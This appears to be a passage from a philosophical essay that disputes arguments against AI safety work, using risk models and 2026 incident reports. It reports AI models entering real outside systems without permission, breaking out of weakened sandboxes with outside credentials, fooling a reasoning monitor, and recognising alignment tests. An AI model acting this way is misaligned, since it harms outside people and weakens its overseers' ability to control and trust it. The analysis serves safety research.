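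They reply to the ethical objection that "nothing in our proposal supports causing accidents to happen". They want to put extra resources into turning accidents into effective policy. A footnote adds that accident leveraging doesn't support allowing accidents either, even if it makes them more likely. They think that allowing an accident, in the morally relevant sense, typically involves someone who would ordinarily be expected to help and who knows they could have prevented it.

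This is a good answer to the charge of causing accidents, but it makes the Crucial Scenario less useful to the anti-safety side. Engineers who withheld a working safety technology, knowing that it would save the city, would be allowing the disaster in this sense. If leveraging only needs extra resources, we can do it alongside accident prevention. Sterri and Skjelbred give a practical reason to do both: you will struggle to use an accident to make the case for safety if you did nothing to prevent it.

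The reply is less convincing about the choice between liability and licensing. *AI Survival Stories* says that liability rules are less likely than licensing to prevent accidents, and treats this as a possible reason to support them. A government that chose liability rules for this reason would accept more accidents in the hope of a ban, which is what Sterri and Skjelbred object to.

### What Anthropic learned in 2026

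Several incidents in 2026 provide a limited test of what people learn from small AI failures. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but had left it open by mistake. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately provided internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, which affected real people and organisations.

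These events were far below the 10,000 deaths that count as a failure in the anti-safety argument, but they led to substantial changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused some tests and some of its higher-risk training, introduced monitors that can block a model's actions in real time, and set new rules for outside testers. In October, it disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates these as much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

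So a company can learn technical lessons from failures that kill nobody. This is some evidence against the idea that only a serious failure teaches us much, and it gives the anti-safety side some support, since minor early failures can be instructive. But Anthropic needed safety work to learn from them. It didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, so nobody could learn from that incident for seven months. Monitoring that reveals small failures is also a safety measure, and it can make later failures less harmful without postponing the first one.

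The first lesson people draw may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. If Anthropic had accepted its first diagnosis, it might have fixed the test environments and paid less attention to the models.

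It is harder to say whether the models themselves improved because of the incidents. When Anthropic recreated part of the most serious one in a simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the company found no single root cause of the biased reasoning, and it suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. It had begun overhauling its training environments in April, before it disclosed any of the incidents, so some of the progress might have happened anyway.

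The incidents did not lead to a ban. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused some of their work, but that "neither is stopping." Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way of pacing development as soon as possible. The absence of a ban fits the prediction in *AI Survival Stories* that very small accidents are unlikely to end AI research, especially when developers can respond by fixing particular faults. We can't infer from these incidents how governments would react to an accident that killed 10,000 people, or whether we would learn enough from one that killed 40,000 to justify the additional deaths.

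The incidents also cannot show that the new safeguards will work on much more powerful systems. Anthropic found that its real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In the Crucial Scenario, the safety technology of 2030 also works on the system it was designed for, but fails ten years later against a stronger one.

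## Whether safety can stay ahead of danger: Superman and Lex Luthor

Cappelen and colleagues think that danger will eventually outrun safety, as it does in the Crucial Scenario, however much safety research improves. They direct their three reasons first at optimists.

Bottlenecking means that safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, from the programmers who write safety code to the switches that cut the power. Cappelen and colleagues think there is a hard limit on how reliable these can become.

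They illustrate the Perfection Barrier with darts. If the bullseye takes up 10% of the board, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing harm doesn't require this precision, because a powerful system can do a lot of harm by acting at random.

But safety can keep improving even as further gains get much harder. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is inversely proportional to safety effort divided by danger. For the risk to fall by a tenth each year, effort then has to grow about 11% a year relative to danger. If every tenfold cut in risk takes a hundred times the effort, it has to grow about 23% a year. That would be hard to sustain, but it might be possible if AI does much of the safety work.

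### The comic-book contest

Equilibrium Fluctuation is Cappelen and colleagues' reply to the hope that AI will become better at making AI safe as it becomes more powerful. They argue that the same abilities can cause harm. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast on average, each will sometimes get ahead of the other, and a short period in which danger is ahead could be devastating.

They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor, who are both getting stronger. Superman may be stronger most of the time, but disaster follows if Luthor ever overtakes him, and "the later the first imbalance, the greater the disaster". So they are claiming both that Luthor will eventually get ahead and that we are worse off if he does so later.

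The analogy also assumes that the contest never ends, but a strong enough Superman could put Luthor in prison. In AI development, the equivalent might be a trustworthy system that reliably makes its successors trustworthy too. Safety would then need to stay ahead only until we had built such a system. Cappelen and colleagues would presumably doubt that any solution could work on every later system, but that is a further claim, which random fluctuation does not establish.

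### How small risks add up

*AI Survival Stories* has a clearer version of the argument. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to keep developing new capabilities that existing safety methods don't fully control. Each one brings a dangerous period that lasts until the methods catch up. Even if safety is ahead most of the time, the risks from these periods could add up to a high chance of destruction over the few thousand years that the paper considers.

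Whether they do depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. The table gives humanity's chance of survival under five invented patterns.

| Risk in each dangerous period | After 100 periods | After 300 | After 3,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 1%, then a tenth less each time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1%, then a tenth less each time, but never below 0.01% | 90% | 88% | 67% | 0 |
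| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0 |
| Either always 0 or always 2%, equally likely | 57% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the risk stays at 1% per period, Cappelen and colleagues are right that humanity is doomed. But if it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each period, the risks add up to only about 10%, however many periods there are. In general, when the risks are independent and always below 100%, we have some chance of surviving forever if their sum is finite, and none if it is infinite.

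Bottlenecking therefore supports the argument more strongly than Equilibrium Fluctuation does. If fallible people and devices keep the risk from ever falling below some minimum, the sum of the risks over time is infinite and failure is eventually certain, though it may be a long way off. With a minimum of 0.01%, humanity still has a 67% chance of surviving 3,000 periods. When the risk shrinks to 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, failure is also certain in theory, but the chance of it happening within 3,000 periods is only 8%.

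The last row is different because the risks are not independent. *AI Survival Stories* notes that small risks tend to accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated. Suppose we think the risk is 1% per period because we don't know whether our safety methods work at all. If they work, we are safe in every period, and if they don't, we face a 2% risk in every period. We then have a 50% chance of surviving 300 periods, not the 5% we would have if the risks were independent. So we can't just multiply out our present estimate of the risk over thousands of years.

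### A margin that rises and falls

We can model the fluctuations by assuming that the margin between safety and danger changes randomly from year to year. Disaster strikes if the margin reaches zero. Suppose it starts at 3 and its yearly changes have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 0.5.

If the margin has no upward trend, it is certain to reach zero eventually. Cappelen and colleagues describe this case, where safety and danger are evenly matched on average. The standard formula for a continuous random walk gives a 6% chance of disaster within 10 years, 55% within 100 and 85% within 1,000.

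But suppose the margin also tends to grow by 0.1 a year. The chance that it ever reaches zero is then

e^(−2 × 0.1 × 3 / 0.5²) = e^(−2.4) ≈ 9%.

The yearly trend is only a fifth the size of a typical random change, but it is enough to give us a 91% chance of never failing. So if Superman's lead tends to grow, we can't infer that Luthor will ever catch up.

To conclude that failure is certain, Cappelen and colleagues must also assume that the fluctuations keep pace with the margin. When discussing mitigation, they say that the range of possible fluctuations will widen as AI advances, but they give no evidence for this. Suppose the margin varies independently from year to year, and its average stays three standard deviations above zero. The chance of failure is then about 0.135% each year, and we have only a 26% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the average instead starts there and rises by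 a tenth of a standard deviation each year, the chance of ever failing is less than 0.5%.

*AI Survival Stories* offers a better reason to expect a thin margin. As long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that developers could give up a little control over a perfectly controlled system for a large gain in power, and that the temptation may be overwhelming in the long run. If developers trade every improvement in safety for more power, the margin never grows, and even modest fluctuations will eventually erase it.

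This is a claim about incentives, so evidence could lead us to revise it and policy could change whether it holds. Liability rules or a limit on the scale of AI training might stop developers from using up the whole safety margin.

### What certain failure means for holists

Holists can grant that failure is certain, because they care about the total outcome. A safety measure can improve that outcome even if disasters keep getting worse as AI becomes more powerful.

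For example, suppose people survive each disaster, the risk is 1% in every period, and a disaster in period *n* does *n* units of harm because AI has become more powerful by then. On average, the first disaster comes in period 100 and does about 100 units of harm. A safety measure that halves the risk delays the first disaster to period 200 on average, when a disaster does about twice as much harm. But over 1,000 periods, the expected total harm falls from about 5,000 units to about 2,500, because there are half as many disasters on average.

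In this example, at least one disaster is almost certain within 1,000 periods with or without the safety measure, later disasters are worse, and AI is more powerful at the first failure if the measure is used. The measure is still good, because preventing a disaster in period 50 does not make the one in period 200 any worse. AI would have been just as powerful by then without the measure.

Cappelen and colleagues could reply that AI would not have been just as powerful without the safety measure, because the early disaster would have slowed development or because the measure speeds it up. This might be true, but in the example, the measure increases total harm only if it more than doubles the average harm of the disasters that still happen. It could do so if developers respond to better safety by building much more powerful systems, but we cannot infer from Equilibrium Fluctuation alone how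 they will respond.

Cappelen and colleagues use all three obstacles, in a looser form, to argue against learning-from-failure holism. Bottlenecking may keep people from applying the lessons of one incident to other systems quickly enough. The chance of a catastrophe grows with the number of incidents, even if safety is improving. As many systems and safety measures develop together, feedback loops between them may produce unexpected and potentially destabilising fluctuations.

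The point about Bottlenecking is reasonable, since lessons that arrive late prevent less harm. But the chance of a catastrophe can keep growing without approaching 100%, as the second row of the table shows. Feedback can also be stabilising. A thermostat uses it to keep a room at a steady temperature, and learning from failure could work similarly, with each accident leading to more caution. To defeat the learning holist, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that the destabilising loops are stronger, but they say only that such loops "may" exist.

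The three obstacles are even less of a problem for the other two forms of holism, which already allow for a final catastrophe.

### If damage has a maximum

The claim that a later disaster is a greater one holds only up to a point. Once a fall is sure to kill a climber, climbing higher does not make it worse. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that "might be fatal".

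That concedes slightly too much. If a fall from 60 feet has a 50% chance of killing the climber and a fall from 90 feet has a 90% chance, the higher fall is still worse. The argument should apply until the chance of death stops rising.

Beyond that point, though, safety measures are clearly good. Suppose AI is already powerful enough that any failure would kill everyone. If the risk of failure is 1% each year, humanity lasts another 100 years on average. A safety measure that halves the risk doubles that to 200 years, although extinction is still certain in the long run. *AI Survival Stories* agrees in a footnote that if every route to survival fails, we should try to lengthen the time before doom.

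So the anti-safety argument is strongest while AI can cause serious disasters but is unlikely to kill everyone, because a smaller failure could still happen in place of a larger one.

A maximum on damage also weakens one of the arguments against mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues claim that mitigation can do harm even if it leaves the average date of failure unchanged, because it may make very early and very late failures more likely. If damage rises ever more steeply, the late failures outweigh the early ones. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure after 10 years does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure after 5 or 15 years gives an average of (25 + 225)/2 = 125. But if damage can't exceed 100, the average is (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5, so spreading out the dates reduces the average damage.

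Cappelen and colleagues doubt that damage from AI has a maximum. An AI system could kill everyone, but it could also enslave and torture us for eternity. If that is possible, extinction is not the worst outcome, and delay might still make things worse.

However, the average damage has to keep rising with power, so worse outcomes must become likely enough to raise the average, not just possible. The Perfection Barrier gives some reason to doubt that they will. A system could kill people by using its power carelessly, but it would need fine control to keep them alive and suffering forever. A more powerful system might have that control, but then we can no longer assume that its power is much better suited to causing harm than to preventing it.

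### Whether safety kept pace in 2026

To test Equilibrium Fluctuation, we would want to measure safety and danger on the same scale over many years. Nobody has done this, but some work from 2026 is relevant to parts of the question.

Gan comes closest to putting both on one scale, in the model of AI development where doing safety research first greatly lowers the chance of losing control of AI. The model uses a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. If the hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of about 1.39 means a 75% chance. As in the table above, long-run survival depends on whether H stays finite.

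In Gan's full-speed scenario, safety improves throughout, but danger grows faster. Safety research cuts the final model's hazard from 5.6 a month to 1.2, but the hazard at the start was only 0.0047. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month period. A lab can get ahead by doing safety research first, but this works best if what it learns from weaker models also protects against stronger ones. If half of this knowledge is lost, safety research must be more productive than the scenario assumes to keep the monthly hazard under Gan's limit.

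Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The main model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It therefore illustrates how danger might outpace safety over a couple of years, but does not cover the thousand years after that.

There is better evidence about how fast AI is becoming more capable. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and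 is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR saw no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If safety research has bottlenecks, it could fall behind capabilities, as Cappelen and colleagues fear. But METR measured progress in capabilities, and AI may be speeding up safety research too. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so AI may help less with safety problems whose solutions are hard to check.

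Anthropic's sandbox tests are more encouraging. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) also judged the newer model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, an intermediate release, on tasks with checkable answers. So greater capability does not always bring more dangerous behaviour.

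But the tests measure how often a model oversteps its limits, not how much harm it could do when it does, and danger depends on both. The rate fell about thirteenfold, but if the newer model could do thirteen times as much damage each time, the expected harm would be about the same. Small rates also add up, as in the accumulation argument. At a rate of 3.1%, there is a 96% chance that the model oversteps at least once in 100 independent scenarios.

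Models may also behave differently outside tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

A developer that misjudges its safety margin could let danger get ahead without noticing, and estimates of the margin can change even when the margin itself stays the same. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which the company said reflected greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic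 risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Even with perfect measurements, it would take a long time to settle the matter. In the random-walk example, the chance of ever failing is 9% with an upward trend of 0.1 a year, while failure is certain with no trend. With a volatility of 0.5, it would take about a century of observations to distinguish the two cases with reasonable confidence. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good news about one kind of behaviour, but we can't conclude from a few months of results whether safety will stay ahead.
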